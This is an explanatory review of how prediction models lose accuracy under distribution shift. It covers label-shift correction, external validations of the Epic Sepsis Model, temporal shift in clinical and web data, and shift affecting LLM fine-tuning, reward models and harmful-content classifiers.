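$$\frac{\text{PPV}}{1-\text{PPV}} = \frac{Se}{1-Sp} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

In the example, an alert multiplies the odds of disease by 0.8/0.1 = 8, from 1:9 to 8:9 at the first hospital and from 1:49 to 8:49 at the second.

The second hospital could raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but it would then miss more cases. The best threshold depends on the benefit and harm of the treatment that follows an alert. If treatment brings a benefit $B$ to a sick patient and a harm $C$ to a healthy one, treating a patient with risk $p$ is worthwhile when $pB > (1-p)C$, or $p > C/(B+C)$. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is a risk of 10%. This rule only works if the model is calibrated at the hospital using it. If the model gives a risk of 15% to patients whose real risk is 5%, doctors who follow the rule will treat them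 and do more harm than good.

### Correcting probabilities for a new base rate

A change in prevalence is sometimes easy to correct. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient with features $x$ has the disease are

$$\frac{P(y=1 \mid x)}{P(y=0 \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid y=1)}{P(x \mid y=0)} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Under label shift, the first factor on the right stays the same. To convert a predicted probability $p$ from the source prevalence $\pi_S$ to the target prevalence $\pi_T$, one only has to replace the second factor:

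$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi_T/(1-\pi_T)}{\pi_S/(1-\pi_S)}$$

Correcting for a drop in prevalence from 10% to 2% multiplies each patient's predicted odds by (1/49)/(1/9), or about 0.18, so a predicted risk of 30% becomes about 7%. This gives doctors the right probabilities, but it doesn't change the order of the patients. The AUC therefore stays the same, and the correction can't recover the PPV lost at a given sensitivity.

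*Prediction of significant prostate cancer in biopsy-naïve men* uses this method to adjust a risk model from a group in which 45.6% of men had significant cancer to one in which 24.5% did. A predicted risk of 50% would become 28% after the correction.

Developers can also create the mismatch by training on a sample that overrepresents patients with the disease, as they often do when the disease is rare. The model then overestimates risk in ordinary use. According to *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, label shift arises this way more often than from a real change in prevalence.

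Something similar probably happened with EchoNext-Mini, a model that detects heart disease from electrocardiograms. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* tested it on MIMIC-IV, a collection of hospital records. Aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, was present in 5.1% of the patients, but the average predicted risk was 35 percentage points too high. A correction based on how common each condition was in the training data, which needed no local diagnoses, reduced the average error across the model's twelve outputs from 25.1 points to 1.4. The correction shifts all the log odds by the same amount, so it could not fix predictions that were too extreme in both directions, as they were for thickened heart walls. Recalibration with local diagnoses did better for the conditions whose local prevalence differed most from the training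 data.

The correction is invalid if sick or healthy patients look different at the new site, because no single adjustment to the odds can fix that. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* describes a model for diagnosing blood clots in the deep veins that was developed on patients in secondary care. Its sensitivity and specificity were both lower in primary care, but under pure label shift neither would change at a fixed threshold. Perhaps patients who have only just gone to their family doctor show fewer clear signs of a clot.

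The correction is also wrong when the model has already accounted for the change. Suppose a model correctly gives older patients a 20% risk and younger ones a 5% risk. Half the patients at the old hospital are older, so the prevalence there is 12.5%. At the new hospital 80% are older, so the prevalence is 17%. This is covariate shift, and the model's predictions are still right. Adjusting them for the higher prevalence would raise the two risks to 26% and 7%, and the average prediction would be 22.5%, well above the true 17%.

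It can be hard to know which situation applies. *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets* tested the correction on 28 pairs of training and test sets. The correction made the predicted probabilities fit the test data better in 20 pairs but not in the other eight. It used the actual prevalence in each test set, so a wrong estimate of prevalence can't explain the failures.

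### Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model

These problems affected the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of hospitals adopted. Epic Systems, an American company whose software stores patient records, released the first version in 2018. The model was a form of logistic regression fitted to data from three health care organisations. It repeatedly gave each patient a score from 0 to 100, and the hospital chose the score that would trigger an alert. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

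In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published an external validation covering 38,455 hospitalisations, with an AUC of only 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, sensitivity was 33% and specificity 83%, so an alert only about doubled the odds of sepsis. Since 6.6% of the hospitalisations involved sepsis, the PPV was 12%, meaning about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

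Other hospitals had similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of version 1 and found a pooled AUC of 0.65 (95% interval 0.61 to 0.70). All 11 estimates from these studies are below Epic's range. The paper reports a total of 922,754 patients, but this figure is a sum of hospitalisations. It probably includes some stays twice, because two of the studies covered overlapping periods at the University of Michigan.

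The pooled figure is a poor guide to performance at any one hospital. The estimates range from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. The $I^2$ statistic, the share of the variation between estimates that sampling error doesn't explain, was 99.7%. Very large samples push $I^2$ up even when differences are small, but here the differences are large enough to matter.

Nine of the estimates come from one study of nine hospitals. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The AUC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of stays involved sepsis, and 0.72 at both of the hospitals with the lowest rates, 4.0% and 4.8%. A higher prevalence can't lower the AUC by itself. The researchers suggest that the AUC was lower at these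 hospitals because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

A fixed threshold can give different results even at one hospital. Patel and colleagues point out that a threshold of 6 gave a PPV of 12% in one study and 8% in another, with almost identical AUCs. Both studies are from Michigan, although Patel and colleagues present this as a difference between sites. The studies covered different periods and defined sepsis differently, and sepsis was less frequent in the second (4.9%, compared with 6.6% in the first). With the first study's sensitivity and specificity, the lower frequency alone would reduce the PPV from 12% to 9%, which is most of the difference.

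### When the predictions count

Part of the gap between Epic's figures and the later ones comes from how researchers tested the model. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a University of Michigan news article about the 2021 study, Singh explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and timed its onset by when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to those of American health agencies. Singh thought Epic's definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to hospitals and patients, but did not think its analysis was wrong.

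Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the timing matters. They tested version 1 on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan and changed only which predictions counted. For each hospitalisation they took the highest score up to a cut-off point:

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
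| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test were treated as signs that clinicians suspected sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. Version 1 used antibiotics as a predictor, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor had already begun treatment. Such a prediction is accurate, but the doctor learns nothing new from it.

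Part of the last drop occurs because there is less information about a patient early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used no clinicians' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUC fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests that it also relied on the orders.

Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83 lies between the values in the first two rows of the table. Differences in timing could therefore explain the whole gap at Michigan without any shift between hospitals. They are less likely to explain the wide variation among the nine hospitals in the other study, because its researchers assessed those hospitals together.

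*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) shows the same effect on PPV. At two county emergency departments in Texas, version 1 of the model produced alerts in 7,183 of 145,885 visits. The PPV was 7.6% when an alert counted as correct only if sepsis followed within six hours, and 31.4% when sepsis at any time during the hospital stay counted. But in half of the cases behind the higher figure, the alert came after the sepsis had begun.

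### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past data. By August 2025, organisations running 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters, including emergency visits, at four American health systems. To compare the sites, they set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases there.

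| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis (hours) | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

MetroHealth, a public hospital in Cleveland, had the best AUC and the best specificity but only the third-best PPV, because sepsis was so rare there. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as at Emory, MetroHealth's PPV would have been about 35%. Oregon had the highest PPV despite a fairly low specificity, because sepsis was most common there.

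The thresholds differ even more than the AUCs. Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25 for version 2 would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three sites. Each site had adjusted the model to its own data before using it, so a score of 25 doesn't come from the same model everywhere. The study therefore can't show how the unadjusted model transfers, but it does show that differences between sites remained after local adjustment.

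The 60% sensitivity excludes some of the hardest cases. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that period. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

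Version 2 was clearly better than version 1, which Wong and colleagues ran silently on the same patients. Version 1 had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs of 7% to 14%. Comparing the two versions on the same patients is fairer than comparing version 2 with the pooled AUC of 0.65 from earlier studies, which would exaggerate the improvement. Version 2 also kept most of its accuracy when only predictions made before clinicians' first orders were counted, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90.

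One reason for caution is that doctors could see the alerts. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis includes those orders, so an alert could raise its own chance of being counted as correct. The frequency of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

### Definitions of sepsis and units of scoring

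Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. They used the same model and the same 198,494 encounters throughout, changing only the definition of sepsis. The positive predictive values (PPVs) are for thresholds that balance sensitivity against false alarms.

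| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The AUCs differ by 0.09 across definitions, almost as much as the 0.10 difference between Wong and colleagues' four health systems. A hospital that compares its result with one published under another definition could easily mistake the difference for a failure of transfer. The model was trained on Sepsis-3 labels, yet its AUC is highest under SEP-1. Its PPV is lower under SEP-1 than under Sepsis-3 because fewer patients meet the SEP-1 criteria.

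The AUC also depends on which patients are included. Under Sepsis-3, it was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. More than two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and most of those patients are easy to rank below someone with sepsis. This may help explain why the AUC differed between the four health systems. At Emory and MetroHealth, which had the highest AUCs, the typical encounter lasted about five hours, compared with roughly a day at Michigan and Oregon.

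Researchers also choose whether to evaluate the model once per patient or on every prediction. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and most studies use only the highest score from each hospitalisation. Suppose a patient's score stays above the threshold for the 72 hours before sepsis begins. This counts as one correct alert if the model is evaluated once per patient. If researchers instead check every hour whether sepsis follows within eight hours, the model is right eight times and wrong 64 times.

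In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated version 2 of the model both per patient and per prediction, using 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston. They set the threshold at 25 and made no local adjustment. Per patient, the AUC was 0.86 and the PPV was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. Per prediction, the AUC was 0.62 and the PPV was 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

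Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual patient-level method is biased in the model's favour. For patients with sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which excluded any earlier false alarms. For everyone else, they took the highest score of the whole stay. Their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, which left less time for a false alarm.

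Scoring per prediction also has weaknesses. With an eight-hour window, a useful warning ten hours before sepsis counts as an error, and the results depend on details of the method. Wong and colleagues, who used a 12-hour window, got AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 per prediction, well above 0.62. Their sites had adjusted the model locally, which probably helped. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated a separate AUC for each hour after admission and then averaged them. If scores are higher and sepsis is more common soon after arrival, pooling all hours raises the AUC because the scores partly reflect how long a patient has been there, much as pooling two hospitals raises it when the scores partly reflect which hospital a patient is in.

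The better method depends on what the hospital will do with the alerts. If an alert puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, scoring per patient is reasonable. If each alert interrupts a nurse, the number of false alerts per sepsis case matters more. In Wong and colleagues' study, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each alert that was followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

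Muting further alerts for eight hours after the first reduces this burden, but Tuttle and colleagues found that it also lowered the AUC per prediction to 0.53. They think early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have come closer to when patients developed sepsis.

### Validation at each site

These results are a strong reason to test a model at each hospital before its staff rely on it. Staff could not have worked out from published AUCs that Michigan needed a threshold of 14, or that four in five alerts at MetroHealth would be false. Hospitals also cannot read the score as a probability. Dutta and colleagues note that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk, and the PPV in their study did not exceed 50% at any threshold. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run a model at first with its scores hidden from clinicians, and to budget for local validation and continued monitoring.

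A silent run prevents alerts from influencing the diagnoses used to judge them, but it delays any benefit to patients. It may also be impractical where staff already depend on an older model's alerts, as they did in the four health systems.

Evaluating a model at a new site takes considerable work. Dutta and colleagues had to match the model's inputs to their own records, write database queries for three definitions of sepsis, check a sample of 35 patient records by hand and collect predictions for more than five months. Adjusting the model to local data takes more work. Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters, and Mass General Brigham used about 250,000.

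Small hospitals may have too few sepsis cases to estimate sensitivity precisely. Estimating a sensitivity of around 60% to within five percentage points takes about 370 patients with sepsis, or more than 18,000 encounters if 2% of them involve sepsis. During the study, Mass General Brigham's two smallest hospitals together had 102 cases under Sepsis-3, which gives a margin of error of about ten points, and 19 under SEP-1, which gives a margin of about 22. Hospitals of this size could combine their data with data from similar hospitals nearby, although the combined result could hide differences between them.

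Accurate alerts also don't guarantee better care. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that linked the Epic model to better outcomes. In that study, the odds of death from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts based on version 1. But the study compared patients before and after the alerts were introduced and identified sepsis from billing codes. If greater awareness of sepsis led doctors to record more mild cases, the death rate among recorded cases would have fallen even if the alerts prevented no deaths.

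## Later periods and new users

Testing a model at the hospital that will use it shows how well it works on recent patients there, but later patients may differ. In April 2020, a sepsis alert at the University of Michigan's hospital began giving false alarms because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients, and the hospital had to turn the alert off. Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023) cite this case in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* to argue that checking a model only before launch is not enough.

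Some changes are gradual. In *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026), a classifier predicted which questions on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, would attract a lot of engagement. Without retraining, its AUC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 over 52 weeks. The final score is worse than chance, so the relation between a question's wording and its popularity had probably changed along with the mix of topics. Retraining kept performance much steadier.

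Other changes are sudden, such as one that Ji and colleagues describe in records of a common kidney test, the estimated glomerular filtration rate. Between 2017 and 2018, many laboratories in their data switched to a different formula and recorded the new results under a different heading. A model from 2017 could correctly predict that a patient would have a low result in 2018 and still be scored as wrong, because the laboratory no longer used the old heading. When the researchers merged the six versions of the test into a single outcome, the 2017 and 2018 models both had an AUC of about 0.91 on 2018 data. The patients' kidneys had not changed, so redefining the outcome mattered more than retraining the old model on new data.

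The third kind of change is the arrival of new users, who may write differently or want different things from those who supplied the training data. This can happen even if existing users behave as before.

### Splitting by date or by user

A random split hides these changes because it puts examples from the same weeks and the same people in both the training and test sets. If a new type of fraud appears in March, the model trains on some of the March cases and is tested on others. In real use, it would have to classify the first cases without having trained on any.

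Whether a shift over time matters depends on what the model is for. *Beyond IID* gives the example of two analysts with the same transaction records. One wants to find past frauds that nobody has noticed. Her test cases come from the same period as her training data, so a random split is right. The other wants to block fraud as it happens. He should train on earlier transactions and test on later ones, because a random split would make his model look better than it is.

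Randomly splitting messages also fails to test performance on new users. Suppose each user of a service has written ten messages, and a developer randomly assigns 10% of all messages to the test set. A test message comes from a user with no training messages only if that user's other nine messages are also in the test set, which has a probability of $0.1^9$, or one in a billion. To measure performance on new users, the developer has to keep each user's messages together, in either the training set or the test set.

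Suppose the model is right on 90% of messages from familiar users and 75% of those from new users, and a third of next year's messages will come from new users. The random split gives an accuracy of 90% and the split by user gives 75%, but next year's accuracy will be 85%. A split by date would come closest if new users had been arriving at a similar rate, because the later messages would include both kinds of user. But it would not show that the loss was confined to new users.

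### The Wild-Time datasets

In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) describe an early benchmark for splits by date. They trained models on data from before a cut-off date and tested them on later data. The table shows their results for standard training. The "earlier period" scores are for new examples from the training years. For the last column, they trained on data from all years and tested on the later period. All numbers are percentages, except those for hospital deaths, which are AUCs multiplied by 100.

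| Task | Earlier period | Later period | Later period, training on all years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of students in yearbook portraits | 98.0 | 79.5 | 94.6 |
| Land use in satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 57.8 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 91.0 |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 | 57.2 |
| Topic of a news article from its headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 78.1 |
| Subject of a research paper from its title | 53.8 | 45.9 | 52.1 |

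The drops from the first column to the second range from 4 to 18 points and average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the original score. Yao and colleagues give an average drop of 20% in their abstract, but that matches neither average.

The last column shows models trained on all years, which allows a mixed-to-test comparison. In five of the six tasks, training on all years recovers about four fifths of the drop or more, so the drop is not simply due to the later examples being harder. These models may have had more training data, which would make the effect of the shift look larger than it is.

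Readmission is the one task where the model trained on all years did worse on later patients than the model trained only on earlier years. Yao and colleagues write that the comparison shows large gaps on every task, but the readmission gap is in the opposite direction, so outdated training data can't explain the 11.7-point drop on that task.

Performance doesn't always decline steadily with time. The yearbook models, trained on portraits from before 1970, did better on portraits from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986. Fashions may have moved away from the training data and then partly back. The number of years since training is therefore only a rough guide to how much a population has changed.

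Like *WILDS*, this benchmark can't show how often performance falls, because Yao and colleagues chose datasets with substantial drops. They also required the drops to be gradual, so they left out a dataset on how strongly drugs bind to proteins, where the drop was large but too sudden. The correlation between predicted and actual binding was 0.72 with training on all years and 0.36 with training only on earlier ones.

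### How often a year makes a difference

Ji and colleagues looked for shifts across 242 health outcomes, without limiting the search to cases where performance was already known to drop. They used insurance claims from over 1.6 million patients, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, to predict outcomes over the following three months. These included new diagnoses, abnormal laboratory results and medical procedures. Each of their 1,010 tasks was to predict one outcome in one year between 2015 and 2020.

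For each task, Ji and colleagues trained one model on the current year and another on the previous year, then tested both on new data from the current year. They could make this comparison because each year had plenty of labelled data. They counted a shift only if the newer model's AUC was higher by more than 0.01 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

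Only 98 of the 1,010 tasks (9.7%) met this standard. Of these, 62 were in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted care. At most 242 of all the tasks were from that year, so the shifts affected at least a quarter of the tasks in 2020 and fewer than 5% of those in earlier years. Before 2020, 32 of the 36 affected tasks were laboratory results, and some of these were affected by the change in how kidney tests were recorded. For most outcomes in an ordinary year, a model one year out of date did about as well as a new one.

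The usual method is to look for a drop in the old model's score. It flagged 72 tasks, but 35 of them did not meet the researchers' standard, and it missed 61 of the 98 that did. One of the missed tasks was predicting who would have a colonoscopy in 2020. The 2019 model's AUC was higher in 2020 than in 2019, but a model trained on 2020 data did much better. Conversely, the 2017 model for slow blood clotting did worse in 2018, but so did a new model.

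Ji and colleagues also searched for groups of patients within each task and found a shift in at least one group in 93.0% of tasks. This figure is much weaker evidence of harm than it seems, because the search looked for patients on whom the older model had the larger error and could use the outcome itself to define the group. Suppose two models are equally good overall, but the newer one predicts higher risks for old men and lower risks for young women. The newer model would look better in a group of old men who fell ill and young women who stayed well. Ji and colleagues tested the groups on new patients, which rules out some chance findings but doesn't solve this problem. A doctor also couldn't identify the group's members before knowing who fell ill.

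Some of the shifts have clear causes. In 2019, fewer hospital patients received a specialist consultation, and the rate fell most among those with heart failure, from 7.5% to 1.8%. Ji and colleagues attribute the fall to Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, no longer paying for these consultations. In 2020, claims for diabetes fell while prescriptions for metformin, a diabetes drug, rose. Patients were making fewer routine visits at which a doctor would record diabetes, so the disease had probably not become rarer.

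### The ageing of clinical models

Small annual losses in performance can add up. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, studied models that use medical records to predict whether patients with a mental health diagnosis will attempt suicide within a year. They trained the models on data from Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts and tested them on data from later years there and at Duke University's health system in North Carolina.

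They define the ageing of a model as the share of its useful performance that it loses over $\Delta$ years:

$$A(\Delta) = \text{average over } t \text{ of } \frac{\text{AUC}_t - \text{AUC}_{t-\Delta}}{\text{AUC}_t - 0.5}$$

Both AUCs are measured on patients from year $t$. $\text{AUC}_t$ is the AUC of a model trained up to that year, and $\text{AUC}_{t-\Delta}$ is the AUC of a model whose training stopped $\Delta$ years earlier. Because the denominator subtracts 0.5, the AUC of chance, the result is the loss as a fraction of the current model's margin over chance. If the current model has an AUC of 0.80 and the older one has 0.77, the ageing is 0.03/0.30, or 10%.

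Models trained on all the years available at the time lost 5.1% after two years and 12.1% after eight. Their AUC in same-year tests averaged 0.80, and from that starting point the losses come to about 0.015 and 0.036, or less than 0.01 a year. An annual check that used Ji and colleagues' threshold could therefore pass the model every time while the loss accumulated. Part of the measured loss is probably due to smaller training sets, because the older models had fewer years of data to learn from.

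Models trained on a single year of data lost performance faster, dropping more than 17% after eight years. They also started from a lower average AUC, 0.763. Training only on the newest data can therefore be a poor way to keep up with change when that data is scarce.

Xiong and colleagues propose ADAPT, a method that combines old and new data. It fits a separate model to each year and treats weighted mixtures of these models as possible futures. It then discards mixtures that perform poorly on current patients and chooses the model that does best in the worst of the remaining futures. ADAPT had an average AUC of 0.815 in same-year tests and lost 2.6% after two years and 7.7% after eight. At Duke it also lost 2.6% after two years, compared with 11.5% for models trained on a single year.

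A model can lose little performance over time and still perform worse than one that loses more. Another method, maximin, guards against the worst case without giving special weight to current patients. Its performance fell by only 5.2% after eight years, less than ADAPT's, but its average same-year AUC was 0.730. On patients from 2020, ADAPT averaged 0.881 across training periods and maximin averaged 0.808.

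The records also span October 2015, when American hospitals switched from ICD-9 diagnosis codes to ICD-10. Ending ADAPT's training data in 2015 instead of 2016 lowered its AUC on 2020 patients only from 0.869 to 0.863. The researchers had grouped related codes from both systems into shared diagnoses, which probably reduced the effect of the switch. ADAPT itself protects only against futures that resemble mixtures of the past, and Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that an unprecedented event such as another pandemic would need other measures.

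### Language models and other people's prompts

Developers often fine-tune language models on prompts from earlier users. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) tests how well such models serve later users, other groups of users and people in other places. Its framework, LENS, uses WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations with OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. Users got free access in exchange for letting researchers use their data.

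Seegmiller and Preum kept the first prompt and response from each English conversation, about 479,000 pairs in all, and grouped them by time, user and place. They sorted the prompts by date into 12 equal parts, which they call months. They treated each internet address as one person and formed eight groups of users according to when people first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day. The places were nine cities and regions, including California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo.

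The study used 192 pairs of source and target settings: 64 for time, 56 for user groups and 72 for places. The pairs drew on 27 source datasets, and the researchers fine-tuned three base models (Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B) on each, which gave 81 source models. They compared each source model with an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on data from the target setting. For each pair, both models answered the same 100 target prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better or declared a tie.

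The source models lost 73% of these comparisons on average, whereas two equally good models that tied 16% of the time would each lose about 42%. The 73% is not a fall in accuracy, and it doesn't measure how much worse the answers were, since a slightly worse answer and a useless one both count as one loss.

The average combines very different results:

| Source and target differ in | Lost | Won | Tied | Lost, excluding ties | Similarity of prompts (MAUVE) |
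|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 44% | 37% | 16% | 54% | 0.54 |
| User group | 87% | 2% | 9% | 98% | 0.61 |
| Place | 88% | 1% | 9% | 99% | 0.05 |

(The first three percentages in each row add up to slightly less than 100%, perhaps because the judge sometimes gave no valid verdict.)

On data from later periods, the source models were only slightly worse than the oracles, although they tended to lose more often as the delay grew. For example, a Qwen2.5-7B model trained on months 0–3 lost 53% of comparisons on month 7 and won 30%. When tested on a different user group or place, the source models almost never won.

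But the oracles differed too, because those for user groups and places trained only on data from the target, while those for time trained on every month up to and including the target month. An oracle for month 5 trained on months 0–5, so its data overlapped heavily with that of a source model trained on months 0–2. This overlap makes the two models more alike and probably explains part of the lower loss rate over time.

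MAUVE measures how similar two collections of text are, on a scale from 0 to 1. It clusters the prompts using a language model's representations of them, then compares the distribution of clusters in the source, $P$, with that in the target, $Q$. To do this, it measures how far $P$ and $Q$ each are from mixtures $\lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$ as $\lambda$ varies. Random samples of WildChat prompts had an average MAUVE of 0.96, so all three types of split changed the prompts considerably.

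MAUVE predicts the size of the loss poorly across the three types of split. Prompts from different user groups were more alike than prompts from different periods, yet the loss rate was twice as high for user groups. MAUVE was somewhat more informative within one type of split. For example, prompts from Tokyo and California were unusually similar for two places (MAUVE 0.54), and the models trained on Tokyo prompts lost 77% of comparisons on California prompts, compared with an average of 88% for places.

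Losing 98% of decided comparisons is surprising for models that share a base and learned from responses by the same company's chatbots. One possible explanation is that a few prolific users supplied many of the prompts in some groups. High-volume users often reused a template with small changes. The published examples from Pennsylvania are scripts about American college sports, and those from Massachusetts are "vividly detailed" stories. An oracle may have trained on many prompts by the same person who wrote the test prompts, even though no prompt appeared in both sets. If so, the results for place reflect individual users more than geography. Language may also contribute, since one of the Paris examples is in French despite the restriction to English.

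Seegmiller and Preum give a random baseline for MAUVE but not for the loss rate. Comparing models trained on two random samples of prompts, using the same judge, would provide one. They also acknowledge the weaknesses of AI judges, and they used only one dataset because few collections of real prompts record dates and users.

The larger Qwen model did no better than the 7B model when each was compared with an oracle of its own size. It lost 45% of comparisons over time and 89% across user groups, while the 7B model lost 44% and 88%. The right training data was therefore just as valuable for the larger model, but these comparisons don't show whether its answers were better than the smaller model's. All three models are small by the standards of 2026. The results apply most directly to a company that fine-tunes a small model on its own customers' prompts, and much less to a large general assistant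 trained on data from many sources.

### Reward models on unfamiliar prompts

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which a person or a program has marked one as better. If it fails on prompts or answers from a new source, it can reward the wrong behaviour during training.

The leading reward models scored 20 or more points lower on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) than on the original RewardBench, a widely used test. About 70% of the new test's 1,865 prompts were unpublished ones from WildChat users. But the drop does not measure shift alone, because the new test also includes harder tasks and most of it offers four answers instead of two, which lowers the score from guessing from 50% to 25%.

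The extra answers alone can lower the score a great deal. If a model ranks the right answer above each wrong one 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it ranks the right answer above all three wrong ones with probability $0.9^3$, or about 73%. Real errors tend to occur together, which makes the drop smaller, but the score would still fall somewhat even if the source stayed the same.

Other comparisons are also hard to interpret. *WildReward* (2026) reports that one reward model scored 94.3% on RewardBench but 63.6% on a test of human preferences, while another scored 90.2% and 61.0%. Both tests use pairs of answers, so the format can't explain these drops. However, people often disagree about which of two answers they prefer, so no model can match all their votes. The RewardBench scores may also be too high. *OpenReward* (2025) reports that the training data of several reward models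 overlapped substantially with RewardBench's test cases.

Better-controlled experiments show smaller losses. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports that one reward model was 72.3% accurate on familiar data, 70.3% when researchers translated the prompts and 65.7% when they replaced some words in the answers with random ones. These changes are artificial, so the results may not predict the effect of real new users. The survey also reports losses of up to 7% when a different language model wrote the answers, which is closer to what happens in practice. Malik and colleagues found that training results could also be significantly worse when the reward model came from a different model family than the language model being trained.

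The reward model that does best on data similar to its training data may not do best on other data. *GRAM* (2025) compared a model that outputs only a score with one that generates its judgement as text. The score-only model did better on new examples from the training collection, but the text-generating model did better on RewardBench.

### Classifiers for harmful content

Classifiers that detect hate speech or dangerous requests often do poorly on data from a new source. *HateBench* (2025) reports that Detoxify, a detector trained on Wikipedia comments, did markedly worse on other datasets. Detectors trained on several datasets generally transferred better. As with reward models, a very high score can be a warning sign. A commercial detector scored 0.999 on HateCheck, a public test, which may mean it had trained on some of the same examples.

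There is some evidence that larger models lose less performance on new datasets. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) found that larger models did better on datasets they had not trained on. A simple classifier built on a large model's unchanged representations also beat a fully fine-tuned smaller model.

Variety in training data can matter more than model size. *UniGuard* (2026) tested safety classifiers on records of AI agents' actions and on two sets of cases that involve applying written policies. A specialised model with 4 billion parameters was the best on agents' actions but weaker on policies. Another model of the same size did well on one of the policy tests but failed on agents' actions. The UniGuard model, with 0.6 billion parameters, was trained on several kinds of input and performed consistently on all three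 tests. Its average F1 score was 45 points higher than that of an existing classifier of the same size.

Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) also trained on varied data in *From Specialization to Generalization*, fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter general language model on 36 English hate-speech datasets. They report substantially better transfer to new domains and languages than specialised classifiers usually achieve. On datasets that were part of its training, the model averaged 70.3, compared with 68.0 for separate models trained on each dataset and 55.3 for GPT-5 mini, a general model with no such training. The datasets define hateful and offensive language differently, and the fine-tuned models had learned each dataset's conventions, so GPT-5 mini's lower score doesn't necessarily mean it is worse at recognising hate speech.

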